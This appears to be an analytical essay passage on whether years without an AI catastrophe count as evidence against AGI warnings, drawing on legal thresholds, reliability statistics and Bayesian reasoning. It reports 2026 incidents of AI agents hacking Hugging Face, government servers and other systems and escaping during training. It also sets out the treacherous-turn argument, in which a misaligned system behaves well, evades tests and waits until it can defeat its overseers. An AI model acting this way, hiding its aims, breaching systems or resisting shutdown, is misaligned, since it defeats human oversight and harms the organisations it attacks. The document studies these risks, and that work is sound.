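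New York's amended act replaces the term "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and lowers the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's almost word for word.

These thresholds are very far apart. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of humanity, well short of the tournament's threshold for catastrophe, whereas one bad train crash can kill or seriously injure 51 people. The choice of threshold also changes the forecasts. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 per cent and of extinction at 0.0001 per cent, a hundred times lower. For 2100, they gave 2.13 and 0.38 per cent, while the AI experts gave 12 and 3 per cent. Hadshar also lists forecasts that use other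 thresholds, including a billion deaths and more than $1 trillion in damage.

AI can easily have a clean record by the standards at the top of the table but not by those at the bottom. Suppose a hospital's AI system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, so the doctor misses a treatable condition and the patient dies. That is a serious incident under the European definition, but a thousand such deaths would not bring humanity noticeably closer to extinction. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. If the parents are right, his death alone ends the clean record under the European definition, but not under any of the numerical thresholds above it.

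Some of these terms describe a risk rather than an event, so they are awkward to use as C. Under California's law, a model could pose a "catastrophic risk" for years without hurting anybody. Premise 3 needs the matching event, which the law describes as harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". "Systemic risk" is harder to convert into an event because its definition has no numerical threshold. The examples in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* range from major accidents to the spread of false content, and by that standard hardly any year since 2020 would count as free of catastrophe.

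The American definitions also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, so an AI weapon that killed thousands of people in a lawful American military operation would not count. They apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is well above the figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Someone who dates AGI to 2020 and uses California's definition would therefore find no catastrophe in GPT-3's record, whatever it had done.

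If the purpose is to test the warnings, C should match what people warned about. Some warned that a large part of humanity would die, and the tournament's 10 per cent is a reasonable version of that, since deaths can be counted. Extinction is a worse choice because, as with the Metaculus question, half of humanity could die and it would not count as a catastrophe. Ord's definition is the closest match for warnings that humans would lose control of the world, but he gives no way to measure humanity's potential. California's threshold is far below the harm that most of the warnings were about, so passing it would not prove them right, though it would be hard to call the years that followed uneventful.

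### How much of the harm must AI have caused?

Most disasters have more than one cause. For example, an attacker might start a pandemic that kills 20 million people, about 0.24 per cent of humanity. He might have to complete about twenty steps and use an AI model for one of them, a laboratory problem he could not solve on his own.

If AI has to be the sole cause, the pandemic doesn't count, because the attacker did everything else. Almost nothing would count under this rule. People build every AI system, supply its electricity and decide where to use it, so someone defending the no-catastrophe claim could always name another cause.

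A stricter-sounding but more useful test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses this test for high-risk systems, such as those in medicine, and accepts cases in which the harm would probably not have occurred otherwise. If AI help never makes an attacker fail where he would have succeeded alone, the chance that it was necessary to a successful attack is:

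> (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

Here p₁ is the attacker's chance of completing the step with AI, and p₀ is his chance without it. AI was probably necessary if the result is above 50 per cent, which happens only when AI more than doubles his chance. An increase from 20 to 60 per cent gives a result of 67 per cent, while an increase from 40 to 60 per cent gives 33 per cent. Nobody will know p₀ for a particular attacker, but experiments that give the same task to people with and without AI could provide a rough figure.

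Small changes in the wording of this test can reverse its result. Under the draft's wording, the test is whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have occurred without the AI. Read literally, this makes AI necessary even if it only saved the attacker a month, because a pandemic that started a month later would have killed different people. The result also depends on what the AI is compared with. If the attacker could have got the same answer from any of three competing models, none of the three was necessary, and each company could say that its model had a clean record. A check on AGI in general should therefore compare what happened with what would have happened if no such model had been available.

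It is easier to show that AI contributed. California's law requires only that a model "materially contribute", though for a biological weapon the help must also be at expert level and not otherwise publicly available in a similar form. New York's original act was narrower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. When a person intervened, those activities also had to be a substantial factor, and the developer had to have been reasonably able to prevent or reduce the harm. The amended act drops this rule, although a developer may still argue that someone else was responsible.

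| Test | Does the pandemic count? |
|---|---|
| Sole cause | No |
| Necessary cause | Yes, if the attacker would probably have failed without AI |
| Contributing cause | Yes |
| California's law | Yes, if the help was expert-level and not publicly available |
| New York's original act | Only if the developer could have foreseen and prevented the misuse |
| Action by the system itself | No, because a person chose the aim |

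The last row affects which warnings the pandemic would confirm. It would support the fear that AI would make terrorists more capable, but would provide little evidence about machines that pursue their own goals. The tournament's organisers asked about engineered pathogens separately, in a survey after the main event. But forecasters who considered AI also named biological weapons as one way it might cause a catastrophe, so this sort of pandemic could belong under either AI or engineered pathogens. A checker should count the pandemic if it passes the necessary-cause test, and record separately whether a person or the system chose to do harm.

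Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, compares a company that releases an AI agent to the owner of a dog that bites someone, who has to answer for the bite even though he didn't order it. That is a sensible rule for assigning legal responsibility, but it doesn't help determine whether the agent acted on its own.

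### Harm without an event

Even a perfect list of events would miss some of what people fear. Suppose AI caused a prolonged breakdown of food supplies that killed 2 per cent of humanity every year. After ten years 18 per cent would be dead, ignoring births. But no more than 9.6 per cent would die in any five-year period, so the breakdown would never meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. California's "single incident" requirement causes a similar problem. Forty accidents that each killed 50 people would cause 2,000 deaths, but none of them would count as a catastrophe.

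Loss of control may not involve any accidents. A bank might let an AI system decide who gets loans, then a ministry might let another draft its regulations, and each change could be lawful, popular and easy to reverse at the time. After twenty years, nobody may understand the work well enough to take it back. An observer would have trouble dating the catastrophe, or even noticing it. One could instead test every year whether people can still run important services without AI, and how long they would need to start doing so again. If that time rises from a week to five years, the absence of any dramatic event is weak evidence that people are still in control.

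AI could also concentrate power without killing anyone. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and police who might refuse an order. A small group with enough AI to replace them could make itself very hard to remove. The American laws count deaths, injuries and damage to property, so a bloodless coup would not meet their thresholds. The European idea of systemic risk includes damage to democratic processes. Ord's definition would include a permanent dictatorship, but nobody can know in a dictatorship's fifth year that it will be permanent.

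Other harm has a clear cause and date but stays hidden. Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators in the 1930s, and the chemicals seemed very safe because they neither burned nor poisoned people. In 1970, somebody could have plausibly said that chlorofluorocarbons had existed for forty years without catastrophe. Chemists worked out in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, and British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. Harm from AI can also take time to discover. Anthropic announced only at the end of July 2026 that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, in tests that went back to April.

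A disaster may also be under way when somebody checks. If an attacker releases a virus on Sunday and the first patient falls ill on Thursday, a report on Monday that no catastrophe has occurred will be accurate but will miss the attack. A waiting period helps, so that in December 2030, for instance, a checker could report that no catastrophe that began before December 2028 had come to light. Two years is more than enough time to notice a pandemic, but it may be too short to reveal a flaw hidden in widely used software, and it doesn't help with a gradual loss of control.

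### The incidents of 2026

The best-known AI incident of 2026 is the July attack on Hugging Face. Depending on the standard, it may well belong to AGI's record. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), OpenAI says the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. Greg Brockman has suggested that Sol, Astra's predecessor, might turn out to have been the first AGI. If so, an AGI took part in a large cyberattack about seven weeks before he announced the AGI era.

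The damage was small compared with the access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and had full control of at least one machine. Hugging Face says the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to the test they were taking, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also obtained passwords and keys for internal services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models that its customers download, The Record reports. Nobody died, and the only indication of cost is the headline of Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), which puts OpenAI's own losses in the millions. Even $50 million would be only 5 per cent of California's threshold,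 and damage to a company's reputation may not count as damage to property.

So the breach was not a catastrophe by any of the numerical thresholds above one death. It meets every part of California's definition except the harm, since the law's list of dangerous conduct includes both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control. The European standard is lower. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events that developers of the largest general-purpose models must report.

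One way to judge whether the breach was a near miss is to ask whether a single plausible change could have taken it past the threshold. Here the change would be in what the agents were trying to do. Many companies use models and software from Hugging Face, and an attacker with that much access might have been able to alter them. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software, caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide. It therefore seems right to call the breach a near miss by California's threshold, although it came nowhere near killing a tenth of humanity. This is a judgement, because Hugging Face might have stopped the agents before they changed anything that customers used.

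Other companies' models also reached real systems during tests. Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems. Axios reports that Meta made a similar admission about hacking before a model's release. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed. The Daily Caller News Foundation writes that Google's Gemini agents "were used" in an unauthorised attempt to hack a nonprofit, but this wording does not make clear whether a person directed them.

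In Australia, an OpenAI agent read non-public files on an internal government server and wrote files to it, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). The Australian government ordered a forensic investigation. How serious this was depends on what the server held. Exposing the records behind Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, would be far more serious than reading some non-public files, because it could affect most of Australia's roughly 28 million people. At $40 a person, the loss would come to $1.1 billion, though a court might not regard the loss of privacy as damage to property.

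More incidents have become public since October. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that Meta's assistant Muse read employees' private Signal messages, which Meta calls "isolated incidents". It also reports that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to get into applications at a security company but obtained no data.

| Incident | Known harm | Verdict by California's threshold |
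|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Five customer datasets and internal passwords; 41 servers affected | Near miss |
| Anthropic's models under test | Three organisations breached; harmful software ran on 15 systems | Neither |
| Meta's model under test | Access to real systems | Neither, on present evidence |
| Google's Gemini agents | An attempt to hack a nonprofit | Neither |
| Australian government server (OpenAI) | Non-public files read, other files written | Neither, unless investigators find much more |
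| Muse and Grok Bot | Private messages read; 31 failed attempts at access | Neither |

Several of these verdicts could change, because the public knows only some of the incidents. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had publicly reported 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the state's claims. According to Inc. Russia, the state also says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations of intrusions, some of which exposed employees' personal data. In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were still working through a far longer list. A catastrophe with 830 million deaths would already be known, but that list might include an unnoticed near miss.

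### Danger or working safeguards?

People draw opposite conclusions from near misses. Lowery (2026) argues in *Rogue AI agents aren’t flukes, they’re patterns* that repeated breaches show companies do not properly control their agents. Someone more optimistic could answer that the agents escaped during tests, which exist to reveal such faults, and that the damage was small each time.

OpenAI's account supports both sides. The company called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", but claimed in its technical report that the safeguards on its released products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The model mainly responsible was an internal one with reduced safeguards. The claim may be true, which would be good news for ordinary users. It is less reassuring about the danger from AI in general, because the attack did not require a public release.

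The order of events also counts against the safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour behind the attack first appeared in May, more than two months earlier, and OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI then discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The Record also reports that when Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack, their safety filters blocked some of the work.

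In a later, more favourable case, on 20 September, an agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot after OpenAI had tightened security. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours until staff stepped in. The automatic stop therefore failed. The delay made no difference with an agent that was consulting a chatbot, but it might have mattered a great deal with one that was spreading harmful software.

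What a near miss shows depends on what kept the harm below the threshold. If the system was stopped by a barrier that engineers had built for that purpose, the event is some evidence that the safeguards work. If the system stopped because it had what it was looking for, or never tried to do worse, the event shows only that it was able to get that far. The Hugging Face breach is mostly of the second kind. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate it told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agent's restraint is mildly encouraging about its aims, but OpenAI had not arranged it.

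NASA once drew the wrong conclusion from a similar record. Pieces of insulating foam hit the space shuttle on many launches, and because the shuttle returned safely each time, managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece broke a hole in the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which disintegrated on its return two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts. The earlier flights had shown that foam could hit the shuttle, and nothing had prevented it from hitting a more vulnerable spot. A near miss should not lower an estimate of the risk unless somebody can name the safeguard that worked. How much it should raise the estimate is a statistical question.

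## What years without catastrophe would show

Premise 4 is that if AGI were as dangerous as people warned, a catastrophe would probably have occurred by now. For a catastrophe to be more likely than not within five years, the chance each year must be about 13 per cent or more, since 0.87⁵ is roughly 0.5. Over the six and a half years that Sloan counts, it must be about 10 per cent or more. So premise 4 is true of some warnings and false of others, depending on the yearly risk they implied and the kind of system they were about.

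### How little a short record rules out

The simplest calculation assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has yet occurred, never changes. If the rate is λ (lambda) per year, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in T years is e^(−λT). Statisticians commonly reject a rate if it would have given the observed record a chance of less than 5 per cent. The highest rate that passes this test is the solution of:

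> e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

After five quiet years, the upper bound is 0.6 a year. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe in any one year is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45 per cent. (The rate is higher than the chance because it is the average number of events in a year if they could recur, and some years would have several.)

| Quiet period | Highest rate not ruled out, per year | Chance of a catastrophe in a year at that rate |
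|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Astra, by early December 2026) | 12 | Over 99.9% |
| 5 years | 0.6 | 45% |
| 6.5 years (Sloan's count) | 0.46 | 37% |
| 30 years | 0.1 | 10% |
| 300 years | 0.01 | 1% |

Astra's three months without catastrophe are too few to rule out even a rate of one catastrophe a month. Ruling out a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe would take three centuries without one. Yet if the yearly chance of losing a tenth of humanity were 1 per cent, that loss would be more likely than not within 70 years.

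*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which deals with self-driving cars, separates two meanings of "confidence". The classical kind measures how severely a test would challenge an unreliable system. The Bayesian kind is the probability that the failure rate is below a given figure, and nobody can calculate it without stating what they believed before the test. These bounds use the classical kind, so a 95 per cent bound of 0.6 does not mean that the rate is probably near 0.6, or that it has a 95 per cent probability of being lower.

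The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating chances with no prior opinion. If n trials have all succeeded, the chance that the next one fails is 1 ÷ (n + 2). After five years without a catastrophe, the rule gives a 1 in 7 chance, or about 14 per cent, of one in the sixth year. But most of this figure comes from the rule's starting assumption that the chance of a catastrophe in the first year is 1 in 2, which hardly anyone believed about GPT-3. The answer also depends slightly on how time is divided, since 60 months without a catastrophe give a chance of about 16 per cent for the next twelve.

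### What engineers learned from software

Engineers faced the same problem when computers took over critical functions in aircraft. A standard often quoted for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program would have to run without failing before anyone could believe that it was this reliable. For an observer who starts with no opinion, they derived:

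> chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the time the program has already run without failing. If t equals t₀, the answer is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for a thousand more. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion, or about 114,000 years. Applied to AGI, the formula implies that after five years without catastrophe, there is an even chance of five more and a 1 in 6 chance of a catastrophe in the next year, which is close to Laplace's figure.

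Observers who start with an opinion can finish with more confidence, but they will have had most of it before the evidence came in. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a program is tested for a thousand hours without a failure. An observer who then gives it a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours must have given it a 46 per cent chance before the test.

People therefore argue about what level of risk to assume before looking at AI's record, and the argument is hard to settle. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, shows how two starting points can give opposite answers. About a hundred major inventions since agriculture have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, from *Homo habilis* onwards, a more intelligent species has arisen from a less intelligent one, and by Alexander's count it wiped out its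 predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. He offers the second figure to mock the method. Five years without catastrophe are far too few to decide between the two estimates.

Testers can save time by running many copies of a system at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is about 1.1 million years with one copy, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

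AI companies can run far more copies than that. A million copies would complete the same ten billion hours in under 14 months, so we can learn a good deal about a popular chatbot's everyday mistakes from its record. We can learn less about catastrophe, partly because copies share the same weaknesses. Butler and Finelli also assume a constant chance of failure on each input, and point out that a changing chance would require even more testing. An AI's chance of failure surely changes, because developers keep adding abilities and permissions.

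During years without catastrophe, developers also find and repair many small faults. These repairs often make the next failure less likely, but the returns diminish. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total time spent on testing grew nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

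The American telephone network shows how suddenly such a record can end. Its switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes out of service a year. On 15 January 1990, a software fault disrupted long-distance calls for about nine hours, as much time as the requirement allowed over 180 years.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt then became whether the test equipment and the program that judged the answers could be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Their work therefore does not rule out showing that an AI system is safe, but it implies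 that a few years of good behaviour alone cannot show this.

### Three hypotheses after five quiet years

A constant hazard is only one possibility. Suppose that someone considers three, and thinks them equally likely at the start:

- AGI carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe every year from the day it exists.
- AGI carries no such hazard, however capable it becomes.
- The hazard appears only above a higher level of capability, which no system has reached during the five years.

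Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the observed outcome if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

| Hypothesis | Start | Chance of five quiet years | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year from the start | 1/3 | 0.9^5 = 0.59 | 0.197 | 23% |
| No hazard | 1/3 | 1 | 0.333 | 39% |
| Hazard only above a higher level | 1/3 | 1 | 0.333 | 39% |

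Years without catastrophe count against an immediate hazard, but they don't favour either of the other two hypotheses over the other, since both predicted them. The probability of the third rises from 33 to 39 per cent only because the first becomes less likely, and the probability of the second rises by the same amount. It is therefore a mistake to treat the calm as a sign that something is biding its time.

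The probability that AI is dangerous at some level of capability, which is the first hypothesis plus the third, falls from 67 per cent to 61. After 20 years without catastrophe, the first hypothesis would be down to 6 per cent and the other two would be at 47 per cent each. If capability stayed below the critical level, waiting longer could never bring the probability of danger below 50 per cent, because the extra years would not test the third hypothesis.

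Engineers who work on self-driving cars have a milder version of this problem. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that showing by mileage alone that disasters are rare would take an impractical number of miles, so engineers look for ways to reuse old evidence. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle completes 200 scenarios in new driving conditions without failing, which gives a cautious assessor about 84 per cent confidence that it is reliable enough. Adding a thousand scenarios without failure from the old conditions raises the figure only to about 90 per cent. With more old evidence, the figure levels off at a limit that depends on the assessor's assumptions, including how closely the new conditions resemble the old.

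Assessors can also carry evidence over from an old version of a system to a new one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that do this by assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption may be reasonable for a car's braking software, but an AI model that is better at its work is not necessarily safer, and if the third hypothesis is right, better performance brings the hazard closer.

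### Why a dangerous system might wait

A hazard could begin at a particular level of capability simply because weaker systems cannot do much damage. A system that knows too little biology to design a pathogen cannot start a pandemic, whatever its aims. The waiting hypothesis adds a strategic reason, which is more troubling because it predicts good behaviour until the disaster.

Suppose training has given a system an aim that its developers did not intend, and the system understands its situation. If it openly pursues this aim while people can still stop it, they will probably shut it down or retrain it. If it behaves well, they will give it more work and access, so it does best by cooperating until it could win a conflict. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating a "treacherous turn".

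In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio explains why cooperation between people may be a poor guide to how a superintelligence would treat humanity. A deal between two parties holds only while neither can be confident of defeating the other. Countries and companies are usually in that position, but a superintelligence and humanity might not be. He adds that a system with the goal of preserving itself has a reason to control or get rid of anyone able to switch it off. That goal might arise as a side effect of an innocent instruction, or a few people might give it to the system on purpose.

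Whether waiting makes sense depends on how long the system expects to last. Say that it has a chance p of winning if it acts now and a chance q of winning later, and that r is the chance that it will still exist, with the same aim, when the later opportunity comes. If it regards failure and replacement as equally bad, it does better to wait when:

> r × q > p

With p at 5 per cent, q at 60 and r at 50, waiting gives the model a 30 per cent chance of success, so it waits. If its developer plans to replace it within months, r might be only 5 per cent. Waiting then gives it a 3 per cent chance, so it does better to act at once, although it will probably fail. The argument is therefore weaker for models that will soon be replaced, unless their successors have the same aim.

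If short-lived models had dangerous long-term aims and knew how soon they would be replaced, some should therefore make early attempts that people could detect. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not wait for a decisive advantage, so not every misbehaving system hides its faults until it has one. But they seem to have been seeking only information about a test, so their conduct is weak evidence of what a system with larger aims would do.

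### Whether the waiting hypothesis can lose

The obvious objection to the waiting hypothesis is that no record could refute it, because a believer can treat misbehaviour as evidence that a system is dangerous and good behaviour as evidence that it is waiting. Anyone who reasons this way is making no prediction, so a sceptic is entitled to ignore them.

Supporters of the hypothesis can answer the objection by saying in advance where the danger might begin. Suppose someone gives equal probability to "no hazard" and "hazard above some threshold", and thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten levels of capability. Assume also, for simplicity, that disaster is certain once a system passes the threshold. If AI passes three levels without disaster, the probability of the threshold hypothesis falls from 50 per cent to 41 per cent (0.7 ÷ 1.7). It falls to 9 per cent after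 nine levels and to zero after ten. Supporters break the rules of probability only if they keep raising the threshold after each safe level without lowering their confidence in the hypothesis.

This is a real test, but a bad one to rely on, because refuting the hypothesis requires building the system and finding out whether people survive. Researchers can get safer evidence by making a system believe it has a chance to escape or seize control. Suppose such an experiment would detect a waiting system 40 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 5 per cent of the time. One clean result would lower the probability of the waiting hypothesis from 50 per cent to 39, and five independent clean results would lower it to 9. The 40 per cent is the weak assumption, because a waiting system that recognises the experiment as a test will behave well in it. If that happens nearly every time,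 clean results provide almost no evidence.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. They asked both groups for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds about an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group said they would be less worried if the answer was no, because years of progress would have passed without those abilities appearing.

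So evidence by 2030 could test their view, but only slightly. For the median pair of one worried person and one sceptic, learning the answer to that question would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Both groups expected 2026 to pass without catastrophe, and most of their disagreement was about the longer term. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

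### AGI in the claim and AGI in the warnings

The argument also fails if "AGI" means a program with GPT-3's language skills in the first premise and a machine at least as good as human experts at nearly everything in the fourth. What people feared from AGI depends on which definition is used.

| Standard for AGI | Quiet period by early December 2026 | What people feared from such a system |
|---|---|---|
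| GPT-3's range of language tasks (Sloan) | 6.5 years | Spam and false news, hardly ever catastrophe |
| Astra's scientific and office work (Brockman) | 3 months | Cyberattacks and help for attackers |
| Expert level at basically any mental task (Bengio) | None, unless Astra or a successor already qualifies | Loss of human control, perhaps soon afterwards |
| Superintelligence (Good) | None, leaving aside Musk's claim | Loss of human control, or extinction |

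Using one standard for AGI throughout fixes the fault, but the argument then no longer supports its conclusion. Premise 4 is false if the standard is low, and if the standard is high, there are no years of AGI without catastrophe to count.

A person can consistently accept that a form of AGI exists and still expect great danger from AI. Scott Alexander writes that GPT-4 "sort of qualifies as an AGI", and in the same post puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 per cent. Someone who quotes only the first statement could cite him in support of the claim that AGI is harmless.

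The middle of the table deserves more attention than either end. Bengio thinks a system that matched the best human AI researchers would be enough to start the dangerous process, even if it fell short of people at other tasks, because a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies to work on better AI without a break. He thinks the move from AGI to superintelligence might then take only months. Christiano, too, expects most of the catastrophic risk to come before AI can outdo people at every task. A fair test of such warnings would start counting the years when a system can do top-level AI research, even if it still cannot learn to drive.

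The same shift in meaning can also help those who warn about AGI. Someone who calls Astra AGI to make it sound alarming should not deny that it is AGI when someone else starts counting its years without catastrophe.

### Predictions that have lost

Some predictions did imply early trouble, and years without catastrophe should count against them in proportion to how much trouble they implied. The next table starts with even odds between a constant yearly chance of catastrophe and no chance, and shows how five years without catastrophe change those odds.

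| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of five quiet years | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 3% |
| 20% | 33% | 25% |
| 10% | 59% | 37% |
| 1% | 95% | 49% |

Years without catastrophe count most heavily against the view that the first machine with broad, human-like abilities would improve itself into a superintelligence within days or weeks. If GPT-3 or GPT-4 was such a machine, this view is close to refuted. Those who hold it can reasonably reply that neither model was good enough at AI research to begin the process, provided they accept some later model as a test. If AI matches the best AI researchers and years then pass without a superintelligence, that will count against Bengio's timescale of "months" in the same way.

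Fears about particular weak systems also have a poor track record. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it was worried about misuse. When it released the model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI had not predicted a catastrophe, but the episode is a reason to be more sceptical when a developer calls its newest model too dangerous to release.

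The enthusiasts can claim, more generally, that breadth without much autonomy or memory now looks fairly safe. Before 2020, a reasonable person could have feared that breadth itself was dangerous, and that any machine able to discuss both chemistry and politics would soon pursue its own goals in both. Hundreds of millions of people have since used such machines without catastrophe.

A few years without catastrophe are only weak evidence against warnings that spread the danger over a long period. By the end of the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the worried group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent. Spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, that risk is about 0.3 per cent a year, so five years without catastrophe lower the forecast only from 20 per cent to 19. If the danger is concentrated in later decades, the reduction is even smaller. The same five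 years barely change the sceptics' median forecast of 0.12 per cent.

### Survivors looking at their own past

Another objection, if correct, would rule out even these small reductions. If AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count the years, so survivors will always find a record without extinction, however dangerous AI is. The resulting bias is called an observer selection effect.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this effect makes people underestimate natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Suppose a huge eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Humanity then gets through the period 55 per cent of the time: 50 per cent because there was no eruption, and 5 per cent because it survived one. Among the survivors, only 5 in 55, or 9 per cent, will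 find an eruption in their past, although the true chance is five and a half times as high. If eruptions always killed everyone, survivors would never find one in their past.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument leaves out some of the evidence. The record does make eruptions look too rare to survivors, but the existence of any survivors is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel out.

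One can check this by comparing the 50 per cent hypothesis with another in which the chance of an eruption is 5 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving the period is 55 per cent under the first and 95.5 per cent under the second. If it survives, the chance that the record shows no eruption is 91 per cent under the first and 99.5 per cent under the second. Multiplying the two steps gives 50 per cent and 95 per cent, which are the chances of no eruption that an astronomer watching safely from Mars would have used directly.

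Thomas uses the analogy of a fishing net to explain why the selection effect seems more important than it is. If a net has six-inch holes, you can't learn anything about small fish from catching only large ones. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Thomas thinks our survival is like this second net. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument about a planet whose sky colour depends on past disasters. Once its inhabitants know their history, they can't learn anything more about the risk from the colour.

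A volcanic eruption still differs from a coin toss in that it can change how many people ever exist. Thomas argues that this should not alter the calculation. If he is right, as the arithmetic suggests, years without catastrophe count for as much as they would in any other record. Someone who fears AI then cannot dismiss them on the grounds that nobody would survive a catastrophe to record it, and the upper bound after five years is still 0.6 a year. The dispute also matters much less if the catastrophe threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, because nine people in ten would be alive to report it.

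### A track record and a safety case

In industries where a failure could kill many people, a company often has to make a safety case before using a system. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use in particular conditions. In it, the company lists the ways the system could cause harm, explains what prevents each one, and gives reasons to trust those safeguards.

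A track record describes what has happened, whereas a safety case has to explain why something will not happen. "No AI has caused a pandemic in five years" is a track record. A safety case might argue that a model cannot design a dangerous virus, that filters would catch it if it tried, and that laboratories would refuse to make the virus. Testers can challenge each claim separately. If a new model turns out to be able to design the virus, the first claim has clearly failed, even though the track record is still perfect.

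The two also work together. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses a safety case made before deployment to estimate how well each barrier works, then updates that estimate with operating experience. One of its examples is a mechanism that must disengage machine-learning perception software when conditions require it. Suppose the starting estimate carries the same weight as 99 successes in 100 attempts, and the mechanism then fails on 2 of 50 real occasions. The combined success rate is 147 in 150, or 98 per cent, so the estimated chance of failure has doubled. If nothing else went wrong on those two occasions, this could happen without an accident, and a count of years without catastrophe would miss the problem.

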